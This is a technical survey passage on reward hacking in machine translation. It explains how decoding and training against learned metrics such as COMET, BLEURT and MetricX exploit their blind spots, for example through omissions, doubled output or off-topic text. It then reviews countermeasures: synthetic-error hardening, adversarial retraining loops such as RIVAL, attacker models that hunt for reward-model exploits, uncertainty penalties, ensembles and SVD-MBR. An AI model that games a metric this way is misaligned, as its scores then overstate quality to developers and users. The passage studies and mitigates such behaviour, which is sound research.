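A metric's accuracy on a test set of randomly sampled errors overstates how well it protects against those errors during optimization, because an optimizer selects the ones that the metric misses. Suppose a metric misses 4% of omissions, in line with MetricX-24's accuracy, and 26 of 128 candidates leave something out. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one omission goes undetected is $1 - 0.96^{26}$, or about 65%. With 1,024 candidates and the same share of omissions, it is almost certain. An undetected omission still has to score higher than the good candidates to be selected.

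The test errors also cover a narrower range than real errors. MetricX-24's synthetic omissions in single-sentence texts always come at the end, and its test set uses the same kind of cuts as its training set. The test shows that the metric generalizes to new sentences, but not whether it would detect a clause missing from the middle.

Of the four projects, only Amrhein and Sennrich's optimized against the metric it had hardened, and it had no human ratings of the results. The papers on SMAUG, xCOMET and MetricX-24 scored fixed translations. Others later optimized against xCOMET and MetricX-24. In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, MBR decoding with xCOMET-XXL did worse than greedy decoding on English–German. Liu and colleagues trained models that exploited MetricX-24, partly through wrong-language output and partly through doubled translations. Only doubled translations are among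 the seven categories.

Neither study included an unhardened version of the same metric, so the synthetic data may have prevented some exploitation. The only direct before-and-after comparison is from 2022. In it, the metric's sensitivity to numbers rose about tenfold, but most of the gap to beam search remained.

### Costs of hardening

Training on synthetic errors adds no computation when the metric is used, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary text is too small to measure. One of the main risks is that the metric starts to penalize valid variation. A translator can write "15" as "fifteen", but a metric trained to penalize mismatched numbers might treat this as an error. Guerreiro and colleagues also noticed that some of SMAUG's insertions and gap-fillings were close to paraphrases, and training on such examples with low scores would teach the metric to reject good translations. *Exploring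 Robustness of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) found that embedding-based metrics were already fairly good at detecting negation errors but poor at recognizing synonyms, so they have little tolerance for variation to lose. None of the hardening studies measured how often their metrics penalized correct rewording.

Adding low-scored examples to the training data can also shift a metric's whole scale. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET in 2024 after removing the best quarter of the English–Chinese ratings, and its average score for the same English–Chinese test translations fell from 0.770 to 0.751. Adding synthetic negatives in only a few languages could plausibly lower the scores for those languages in a similar way. A constant shift doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it affects comparisons between languages and any filter with a fixed threshold.

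MetricX-25 has a related mismatch. Its scores can exceed 25, because long texts can contain many errors, but the worst synthetic examples are still labeled 25. Six major errors in a long document add up to 30, which is nominally worse than an empty translation. Juraska and colleagues consider the label reasonable because most of the synthetic examples are single sentences. The mismatch could still matter for a decoder that chooses between translations of whole documents.

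Developers also have to know which errors to create. Their tools limit the choice, since SMAUG can reverse the meaning only of English sentences, and at the time it couldn't find names in Portuguese. More fundamentally, developers can only write a rule for an error that someone has already noticed. Amrhein and Sennrich recommend searching for new errors by running MBR decoding with each new metric and reading what it selects. Besides errors in numbers and names, they found reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds this way, but they added neither of these to the training data.

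## Retraining a metric on outputs that exploit it

Nobody would have put hotel reviews on a list of synthetic errors, yet a translation model learned to write them in a single training run against BLEURT. Another approach is to use the optimizer itself to find the errors, in a loop:

1. Optimize a translation system against the metric, by decoding or by training.
2. Collect its outputs.
3. Label them. Either people rate them, or a program pairs each one with a trusted translation of the same source and assumes that the trusted one is better.
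4. Retrain the metric with the new examples and start again.

The loop also targets errors that survive retraining, because the optimizer tends to select them and they then enter the next training set.

The labeling method used in the third step matters. Human raters can recognize when an optimized output is an improvement. Pairing the output with a trusted translation requires no raters, but it always labels the output as worse, even if it is better.

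### The game in RIVAL

Li and colleagues developed RIVAL in 2025, after their subtitle translator had learned to exploit a fixed reward model. The reward model is a learned metric that sees only the source and the translation. RIVAL treats training as a game between this reward model $r$ and the translation model $\pi$:

$$\min_{r} \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{trusted}}\left[r(x, y)\right].$$

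The translation model tries to close the gap in score between its own outputs and the trusted translations, and the reward model tries to widen it. They take turns. In each round:

1. The current translation model translates the source texts, and a program pairs each output with a trusted translation. For subtitles this came from GPT-4o, and for the WMT data it was the reference.
2. The program discards pairs that are nearly identical.
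3. The reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, trains to score the trusted translation of each pair higher. Some outputs from earlier rounds stay in the training data.
4. The translation model, which has 7 billion parameters, trains against the now frozen reward model with GRPO, sampling 16 translations per source.

The published results cover three rounds. In the first, the reward model has been trained only on the starting model's outputs, so this round gives the result without iteration.

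The objective as written also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, but the published settings give this penalty a weight of 0. Retraining was therefore the main safeguard, and the earlier failure with a fixed reward model is not evidence against KL penalties.

Training on the contrast alone was unstable, so Li and colleagues added a "quantitative reward". A second output of the reward model learns to predict the translation's BLEU score against the trusted translation. Unlike BLEU, this output can score a new translation without a reference. Its predictions are imprecise, with an average error of 0.19 on a scale where a perfect match is 1. In one example, it predicted 0.29 when the true BLEU was 0.11. Since the prediction comes from a neural model, the translation model could in principle exploit it too.

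### Three rounds of RIVAL

The reward itself can't show whether iteration helped, because each round has a different reward model. The other measures can. On Chinese–English subtitles, where the researchers used only the contrast, GPT-4o graded translations from 1 to 4 on four criteria, one of which was accuracy:

| Model | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, average | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.03 |
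| Fine-tuned on trusted translations | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First round | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Second round | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Third round | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The second round did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which the first had not. In the third, GPT-4o's scores fell while COMETKiwi rose slightly, so a developer watching only COMETKiwi would have kept going. (The printed averages differ by up to 0.05 from the means of the four grades, so small differences deserve little weight.)

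GPT-4o is also a poor judge here because it wrote the trusted subtitles and its grading prompt included a reference translation, so a model could raise its score by imitating GPT-4o. It gave its own translations 4.00 out of 4. But three outside volunteers also rated subtitle translations, and the researchers report that their ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes the scores more credible.

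The WMT experiments show what the BLEU prediction adds:

| Model | BLEU, En–Zh | COMETKiwi, En–Zh | BLEU, Zh–En | COMETKiwi, Zh–En |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Fine-tuned on trusted translations | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Contrast only, first round | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Contrast only, second round | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
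| Contrast only, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| With BLEU prediction, first round | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| With BLEU prediction, second round | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| With BLEU prediction, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

With the contrast alone, BLEU fell in every round after the first while COMETKiwi rose. Ye and colleagues saw the same divergence when they trained on COMET-family scores without BLEU. The divergence is more surprising in RIVAL, because the reward model was learning to prefer the references and BLEU measures overlap with them. The translation model may have picked up the references' general style without their wording. It could also have found legitimate rewordings, but no people rated the WMT outputs to check.

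With the BLEU prediction, both measures rose in every round. BLEU was now close to the optimization target, but COMETKiwi was not part of the reward and ended slightly higher than with the contrast alone. The final model beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.6 to 1.2 BLEU and 1.2 to 1.7 COMETKiwi. The comparison lacks a run with a fixed reward model and the same total amount of training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from retraining the reward model and how much from training longer.

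Performance declined on language pairs outside the training data. On English–German, the version with the BLEU prediction fell from 27.23 BLEU and 71.53 COMETKiwi before training to 25.25 and 68.74 after three rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores further, to 22.16 and 67.88.

### A score for resemblance

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what a reward model learns from this kind of contrast. They studied chat models, but the result applies to any text. With unlimited data and capacity, the best possible score is

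$$r^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every output. An output scores well if the trusted translator would produce it more often than the current model does. Quality matters only insofar as it affects those two probabilities.

Take the German "eventuell" again, with invented frequencies for three translations of it. The last column mixes the model's outputs from both rounds in equal parts:

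| Translation | Trusted | Model, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Model, round 2 | Score, round 2 | Score with old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may" | 69% | 75% | −0.1 | 19% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| "possibly" | 30% | 5% | 1.8 | 80% | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| "eventually" (wrong) | 1% | 20% | −3.0 | 1% | 0.0 | −2.4 |

In round 1 the score penalizes the false friend "eventually", but it also strongly favours "possibly" over "may", although both are correct. The model then almost stops making the mistake but uses "possibly" too often. A reward model trained only on these new outputs scores "eventually" above "possibly", because the outputs contain few examples of the mistake and many of the overuse. Keeping the old outputs in the training data restores the penalty.

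RIVAL keeps some old outputs for a similar reason. Ma and colleagues tested the idea by filling half of each reward-model batch with earlier comparisons. Compared with training on new outputs only, this raised scores from several judge models by 1 to 2 percentage points. The reward model did worse than chance at telling new outputs from trusted ones once, down from six times.

The formula also limits the model to the quality of the trusted translator, because once the model produces every output as often as the translator does, the score is constant and the model can learn nothing more from it. This limit is acceptable if the trusted translations are much better than the model's. If they are worse, as the human references were in the 2024 Gemini experiments, the loop makes the model translate worse, just as a likelihood loss on those references would.

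The reward model's accuracy does not reveal this. Even the near-perfect accuracy in the subtitle experiment could come from any consistent quirk of either system.

Even so, there is good evidence from chat models that a contrast works better when the reward model keeps learning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Against a frozen reward model, the student began writing overlong answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. With a reward model that trained alongside the student, they saw no such failure in roughly 2,400 steps. Human judges compared this second student's answers with those of the original model and of a model fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the student's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of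 the time. The researchers chose checkpoints partly by answer length, which could have hidden some milder exploitation.

The two models also have to stay evenly matched. When Chi and colleagues skipped the reward model's initial training, the student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes the opposite risk, in which the reward model learns too quickly and gives the music model no useful signal. To prevent this, training began with one reward-model update for every five music-model updates.

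### Deciding which outputs are bad

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, labeled the optimized model's outputs instead of assuming they were worse. In each of four rounds, the current chat model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger "gold" reward model, used in place of human raters, picked the better response in each pair. Because both responses came from the optimized model, the smaller reward model learned to tell better optimized outputs from worse ones.

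In the first round, the gold score turned negative once training had moved the model more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after four. Choosing among 128 candidates moves a system less than 4 nats, so these results are more relevant to training than to decoding.

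Retraining the reward model on data from all rounds and restarting the chat model from its original weights each round helped most. A chat model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from exploits it had already learned. RIVAL's published algorithm continues from the previous round, so restarting might improve it.

Without raters, a developer can try to pick out only the outputs that are probably bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate chat model purely to attack a reward model $R_1$. A second reward model $R_2$ helped identify overrated responses. The attacker's own reward was

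$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above its average for the prompt,} \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda$ around 10 and $C$ a large constant, the attacker does best with responses that $R_1$ scores high and $R_2$ scores very low. The researchers kept only cases of extreme disagreement, paired each with an ordinary response labeled as the better one, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data.

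Human judges who checked the attacks on three leading reward models disagreed with the reward model's preference in 79% to 100% of the attacker's pairs. When the responses came from a chat model that had trained too long against the reward model, the judges disagreed in only 18% to 24% of pairs. Many of those responses were good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. If translation is similar, labeling every optimized output as bad would be wrong more often than right. The attacker's pairs still contain some wrong labels, and the method can't find errors that both reward models share.

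After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Chat models could then train against the hardened reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality dropped below its starting level, but their peak quality improved only slightly. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another.

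### Few attempts in translation

RIVAL appears to be the only published translation study that runs the whole loop of finding outputs that exploit a metric and retraining the metric on them. Other studies have done only part of this. Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to find COMET's errors, but retrained it on synthetic copies of those errors. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) used automated attacks on metrics to explain their behavior. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET by changing words and characters, and left more robust training to future work.

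Kovacs and colleagues suggested training a metric on human-rated outputs of MBR decoding and QE reranking, or training it adversarially. No published metric seems to have been deliberately trained on such ratings. The usual training data may include some anyway, since at least one WMT 2024 system used MBR decoding with COMET and people rated its output.

The cost of human ratings is one obstacle. Kovacs and colleagues needed 29,600 annotated translations for their human evaluation, even with only one rater for each, and retraining in a loop would need new ratings every round. But their published dataset is slightly larger than the set of about 25,000 translations used in xCOMET's last training phase, so a first experiment would not need any new annotation.

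Kovacs and colleagues also warn that a metric trained this way may not generalize beyond the translation model and utility that produced its examples. The chat experiments give some support to this concern, because the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found for one reward model worked weakly or not at all on the others. One reward model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another missed gibberish in the middle of long answers, and a third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Developers would therefore probably have to repeat the search for attacks with each new metric.

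## Penalizing uncertain scores and filtering noise from them

Retraining a metric corrects errors that someone has already found. A decoder can also guard against unknown errors if the metric estimates how far off each score might be. It then deducts more from the less reliable scores:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \mu(h) - \lambda\,\sigma(h).$$

Here $\mu(h)$ is the candidate's score, $\sigma(h)$ is the estimated standard deviation of the score's error, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. Suppose candidate A scores 0.86 with a deviation of 0.05, and B scores 0.84 with a deviation of 0.01. Without the penalty, the decoder selects A. With a weight of 1, A drops to 0.81 and B to 0.83, so the decoder selects B. Any weight above 0.5 has this effect, because A leads by 0.02 and the deviations differ by 0.04.

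B is also the better choice for a developer who cares only about average quality. If the true quality of the candidates for this sentence averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, regression to the mean gives an expected quality of

$$0.80 + (\mu - 0.80)\,\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + \sigma^2},$$

which is 0.816 for A and 0.836 for B. The exact correction depends on how far a score lies above the average, so a fixed $\lambda$ only approximates it.

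### Noisy ratings and unfamiliar text

A score can be uncertain because human ratings are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the metric was trained on little text of the kind it is scoring (epistemic uncertainty). More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but raters would still disagree.

The decoder should penalize uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar text, but not uncertainty that comes from disagreement among raters. When the text is unfamiliar, the metric's predicted average rating may be wrong, and the decoder may exploit the error by choosing translations that score too high. Raters may disagree about a colloquial translation and still give it a high average rating, such as 0.86, so a penalty for their disagreement would push the decoder toward blander wording.

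Poor references also make scores noisy. In MBR decoding, a bad pseudo-reference affects every candidate's score, so it makes more sense to give that pseudo-reference less weight than to penalize the candidates.

### Estimating the deviation

Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, tried two ways of estimating the deviation for COMET. The first used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They left it on during scoring, so every run gave a slightly different score, and took the mean and variance of 100 runs. The second used an ensemble of five copies of COMET trained from different random seeds. With several references, they averaged over the references within each run before measuring the spread across runs. MBR decoding could treat its pseudo-references the same way.

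One of their examples is a Russian translation of "That's not going to work" that actually means "that's not willing to work". Raters gave it −0.815 on a standardized scale, but COMET gave it 0.586. The uncertainty-aware version gave it an average of 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22. It gave a correct translation 1.023, with an interval from 0.673 to 1.374. The correct translation's average is 0.87 higher, and the lower end of its interval is 1.59 higher.

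A metric can also learn to predict its own variance. Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave COMET a second output for this and trained both outputs with the loss

$$\frac{(q - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the human rating. A large $\sigma^2$ makes a big error cheaper, but the logarithm makes a large $\sigma^2$ costly in itself. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ matches the typical squared error on similar inputs, so this output mainly captures rating noise. The researchers also trained a separate error predictor. It learns from held-out ratings how far COMET's score will be from the human one.

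One test compared average uncertainty on English–Russian news, which resembles COMET's training data, with that on TED talks, which do not. The error predictor correctly gave higher uncertainty for the talks. Predicted variance was about the same for both. Dropout and ensembles gave lower uncertainty for the talks, so a decoder that penalized their uncertainty estimates could favour unfamiliar text. Predicted variance did better than dropout and ensembles at a different task, identifying the worse of two human references.

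The next table shows how well each estimate correlated with the actual size of COMET's errors:

| Estimate | Plain ratings, WMT 2020 | MQM ratings, WMT 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Predicted variance | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| Predicted variance with dropout | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| Error predictor | 0.182 | 0.285 |

These correlations are less discouraging than they look, because a score with a large deviation can still happen to be accurate. If errors are normally distributed and their true deviation varies by about 30% around its average, even perfect knowledge of the deviation would give a correlation of only 0.36. The error predictor looks like the most suitable of these estimates for decoding, but it was trained on the errors COMET makes on ordinary WMT translations and may be no better than COMET at recognizing an exploit.

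### Intervals that contain the human rating

An estimated deviation also has to be the right size. Glushkova and colleagues used validation data to rescale the variances, then measured the average gap between an interval's confidence level and the share of ratings that fell inside it. On English–German MQM ratings, the gap was 0.094 when every translation got the same variance, 0.035 with the ensemble and 0.024 with dropout.

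Later work found larger problems. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, checked how often a nominal 90% interval contained the human rating. They then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Take rated translations that the metric did not train on. About 1,000 are usually enough.
2. For each, divide the distance between score and rating by the half-width of the interval.
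3. Find the value $\hat{q}$ that is just large enough to cover 90% of these ratios.
4. Multiply the half-width of every new interval by $\hat{q}$.

| Estimate | Original coverage | After rescaling | After conformal correction | $\hat{q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.01 |
| Ensemble of five | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 7.06 |
| Predicted variance | 82.2% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.31 |
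| Error predictor | 86.2% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.14 |

The correction multiplies every candidate's deviation by the same number, so in decoding it is equivalent to choosing $\lambda$. A 90% interval extends 1.64 corrected deviations on either side of the score. Measured in uncorrected deviations, its lower end is about 13 below the score for dropout and 2.1 below for predicted variance, so a $\lambda$ that suits one estimate may have almost no effect with another.

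The 90% coverage is an average over all translations. Among those that raters placed at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, the corrected dropout intervals contained the rating less than half the time. Zerva and Martins tried a separate $\hat{q}$ for each quality band, but at test time they had to assign translations to bands by predicted quality. A bad translation that the metric overrates then gets the correction meant for good translations. Coverage of very poor translations improved but stayed far below 90%.

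The guarantee also assumes that new translations come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, confirmed that conformal intervals for translation quality work best when this assumption holds. A decoder violates the assumption by selecting translations for their high scores.

None of these studies used the uncertainty estimates as a decoding objective. Glushkova and colleagues came closest when they tried to find the worst 2% of English–German translations. They found more of these by ranking translations on their estimated probability of falling below a quality threshold than by ranking them on COMET's scores.

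### Worst-case and variance-penalized reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested conservative scoring directly on chat models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimization averages the scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest, much as the maximum-rank ensembles for translation use each candidate's worst rank. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

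Subtracting the variance requires a different weight from subtracting the standard deviation. Candidates A and B above have variances of 0.0025 and 0.0001, so B wins only if the weight exceeds 8.3. Coste and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 worked best for their reward models, whose scores are on a different scale.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to give the "gold" score, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million parameters. To imitate disagreement between raters, they also ran a version with 25% of the training labels wrong. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. As the search widened, the gold score did not decline under either conservative method, but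 it did decline under mean optimization with noisy labels.

Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative methods reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but on both summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

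Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices. Ensembles of five therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but both kinds beat a single model. When the researchers combined the members' scores, taking the minimum worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Coste and colleagues, however, had got good results with worst-case optimization, which uses the minimum.

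No ensemble eliminated exploitation, because some errors were common to all the members. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. An invented example with five metrics shows why a penalty for disagreement does not help in such cases:

| Candidate | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus deviation | Minimum |
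|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 0.82, 0.84, 0.83, 0.85, 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Overrated by two metrics | 0.97, 0.96, 0.78, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Overrated by all five | 0.88, 0.89, 0.87, 0.88, 0.88 | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.87** |

Of the first two candidates, the mean selects the overrated one, while both conservative rules select the good translation. All three rules rank the third candidate above both, and its low deviation makes it look especially safe.

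An ensemble of five COMET models fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder resembles the weaker kind of ensemble in this study. Metrics built on different pretrained models should differ more often in how they score exploits, except where the errors come from ratings they were all trained on.

Training a reward model on preferences fixes only the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all the scores for that prompt. A minimum or median over several models then means little. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the constant by pulling the scores for each pair of responses toward a sum of zero. COMET does not have this problem because metrics trained on absolute ratings already share a scale.

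### Uncertainty about the translation model

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) has a similar name but deals with uncertainty about the model that generates the text rather than the metric. Training data never fully determines a model's weights, and different plausible weights produce different outputs. Suppose one version of a translation model renders "eventuell" as "eventually" in 60% of its samples, and three other versions each do so in 10%. If all four supply equal numbers of pseudo-references, the mistake appears in 22.5% of them, below the one-third threshold in the earlier false-friend example.

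This would address errors that one version of the translation model makes often, but not the metric's own errors.

### SVD-MBR step by step

Soetedjo and colleagues, who had found that every MBR variant they tested overfitted its utility, proposed filtering the utilities before averaging them. Their method, SVD-MBR, starts from the table $M$ that ordinary MBR decoding computes, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference:

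1. Subtract the mean of the whole table from every entry and divide by the standard deviation of the whole table.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), $M = U \Sigma V^\top$. This writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern is a column of candidate values multiplied by a row of pseudo-reference values.
3. Keep the first $k$ patterns and discard the rest, which gives $\hat{M} = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$.
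4. Average each row of $\hat{M}$ and output the candidate with the highest average.

The first step alone does not change the ranking, because it shifts and scales every entry equally. Standardizing each row separately would give every candidate an average of zero.

The idea is that the strong patterns reflect agreement among the samples and the weak ones reflect noise in the metric. A little algebra shows what the filter does to the ranking. Since $\hat{M} = M V_k V_k^\top$, the row averages are

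$$\frac{1}{|R|}\hat{M}\mathbf{1} = M w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{|R|} V_k V_k^\top \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Every candidate's filtered score is a weighted sum of its original scores, with the same weights $w$ for all candidates. SVD-MBR is therefore MBR decoding with reweighted pseudo-references. Model-based MBR decoding also reweights them, but it uses the translation model's probabilities, whereas here the weights come from the utility table.

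In this invented example, the fourth pseudo-reference is an odd sample whose scores don't follow the pattern of the others:

| Candidate | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Ordinary average | Filtered, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.853 | **0.880** |
| Q | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | **0.863** | 0.854 |
| T | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.718 | 0.706 |

With $k = 1$, the four pseudo-references get weights of about 0.33, 0.26, 0.33 and 0.07, rescaled to sum to 1. Ordinary MBR decoding selects Q because it scores high against the odd sample, while SVD-MBR selects P.

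### A bias that every pseudo-reference shares

The same algebra shows that the filter does not remove a bias common to all the pseudo-references if its weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the metric overrates one candidate by $b$ in every comparison. With the weights held fixed, the candidate's filtered score rises by $b$ times their sum, which equals $\lVert V_k^\top \mathbf{1} \rVert^2 / |R|$ and can't be negative. After rescaling, the candidate gains the full $b$, as in ordinary MBR decoding.

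The bias changes the table and so shifts the weights slightly, but this offers no reliable protection. If the metric overrates Q by 0.05 against all four pseudo-references, the weights become about 0.29, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.18, and Q beats P by 0.91 to 0.86. The filter cannot distinguish a constant bias from real quality, since both raise a whole row, so the overrated "It is raining ropes" translation would keep its advantage.

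SVD-MBR can therefore help only with errors that vary from one pseudo-reference to another.

### Gains, and the choice of *k*

Soetedjo and colleagues tested the filter on the same English–German candidates as in their study of pseudo-reference counts. The table shows how much SVD-MBR changed the average standardized score on the off-target metrics, relative to ordinary MBR decoding with 256 pseudo-references:

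| Utility | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060 | +0.014 |
| BLEURT | +0.210 | +0.124 | +0.063 |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| BERTScore | +0.086 | +0.039 | +0.060 |

BLEURT benefited most. For comparison, increasing the pseudo-references from 32 to 256 in ordinary BLEURT decoding raised the same average by 0.088. At $k = 1$, the outputs gained 0.56 BLEU, recovering about two fifths of what MBR decoding with BLEURT had lost relative to plain sampling. Their BLEURT score fell by 1.01 points, but they kept most of the 7.4-point gain on that metric.

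There is little sign that exploitation of COMET fell. At $k = 2$, COMET's own score rose by another 0.17 points and BLEU fell by 0.05. The change in the off-target average was statistically significant with 32 pseudo-references (+0.082) but not with 256.

The best $k$ depends on the utility, with one component working best for BLEURT and BERTScore and two for chrF and COMET. As $k$ increases, the choice moves closer to that of ordinary MBR decoding, because keeping every component reproduces the original table. The researchers compared the three values of $k$ on the test set, so a developer would need separate data and some off-target measure to choose among them.

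Lexical utilities benefit less because their tables are harder to summarize with a few patterns. The first component accounts for 76.5% of the variance in the COMET tables but only 48.4% in the BLEU tables. BLEU depends on the exact words that two sentences share, so much of its useful information is specific to individual pairs, and the filter discards it along with the noise. For example, one source sentence is "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?" With BLEU as utility, ordinary MBR decoding selected a sound German translation, while SVD-MBR selected "Muss ich Zölle oder Zölle bezahlen?", which means "Do I have to pay customs duties or customs duties?" The two translations had the same BLEU score, but the COMET score fell from 94.1 to 59.4.

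To test whether the discarded components were noise, the researchers also correlated the amount discarded for each sentence with the change in its off-target scores. For COMET, the correlation never exceeded 0.07, and for BLEURT with 256 pseudo-references it was between −0.03 and 0.01. These weak correlations give little support to their claim that the filter removes noise from neural metrics. The score gains are better evidence, but no human raters checked them.

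SVD-MBR usually leaves the output unchanged. With BLEURT as the utility and $k = 1$, the off-target average was identical for 1,475 of the 2,037 sentences, better for 327 and worse for 235. On German–English, using BERTScore as the utility gave significant gains on all the off-target metrics at $k = 1$, while using chrF gave no overall improvement at any setting.

### What the estimates cost to compute

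The methods differ widely in how many times the metric has to run for each score:

| Method | Runs per score | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100 | None |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | Five training runs |
| Predicted variance | 1 | Retraining with a second output |
| Error predictor | 2 | A second model and held-out ratings |
| Conformal correction | No extra runs | About 1,000 rated translations |
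| SVD-MBR | 1 | One matrix decomposition per source sentence |

With 128 candidates, dropout would need 12,800 runs per source sentence for QE reranking, and about 1.6 million comparisons for MBR decoding with the same candidates as pseudo-references. Dropout also changes COMET's sentence encodings in every run, so a program could reuse them only within a run.

Developers of reward models have looked for ensembles that need less memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles of small adapters need extra memory and computation, and estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce these demands, such as putting several output layers on one shared network or averaging the weights of several reward models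 into one. Members that share most of their network will probably share more of their errors too, so they may show less of the disagreement that the penalty relies on.

SVD-MBR needs no extra metric runs. Decomposing a 256-by-256 table takes on the order of $256^3$, or 17 million, arithmetic operations, far fewer than a neural metric needs to fill the table's 65,536 entries.
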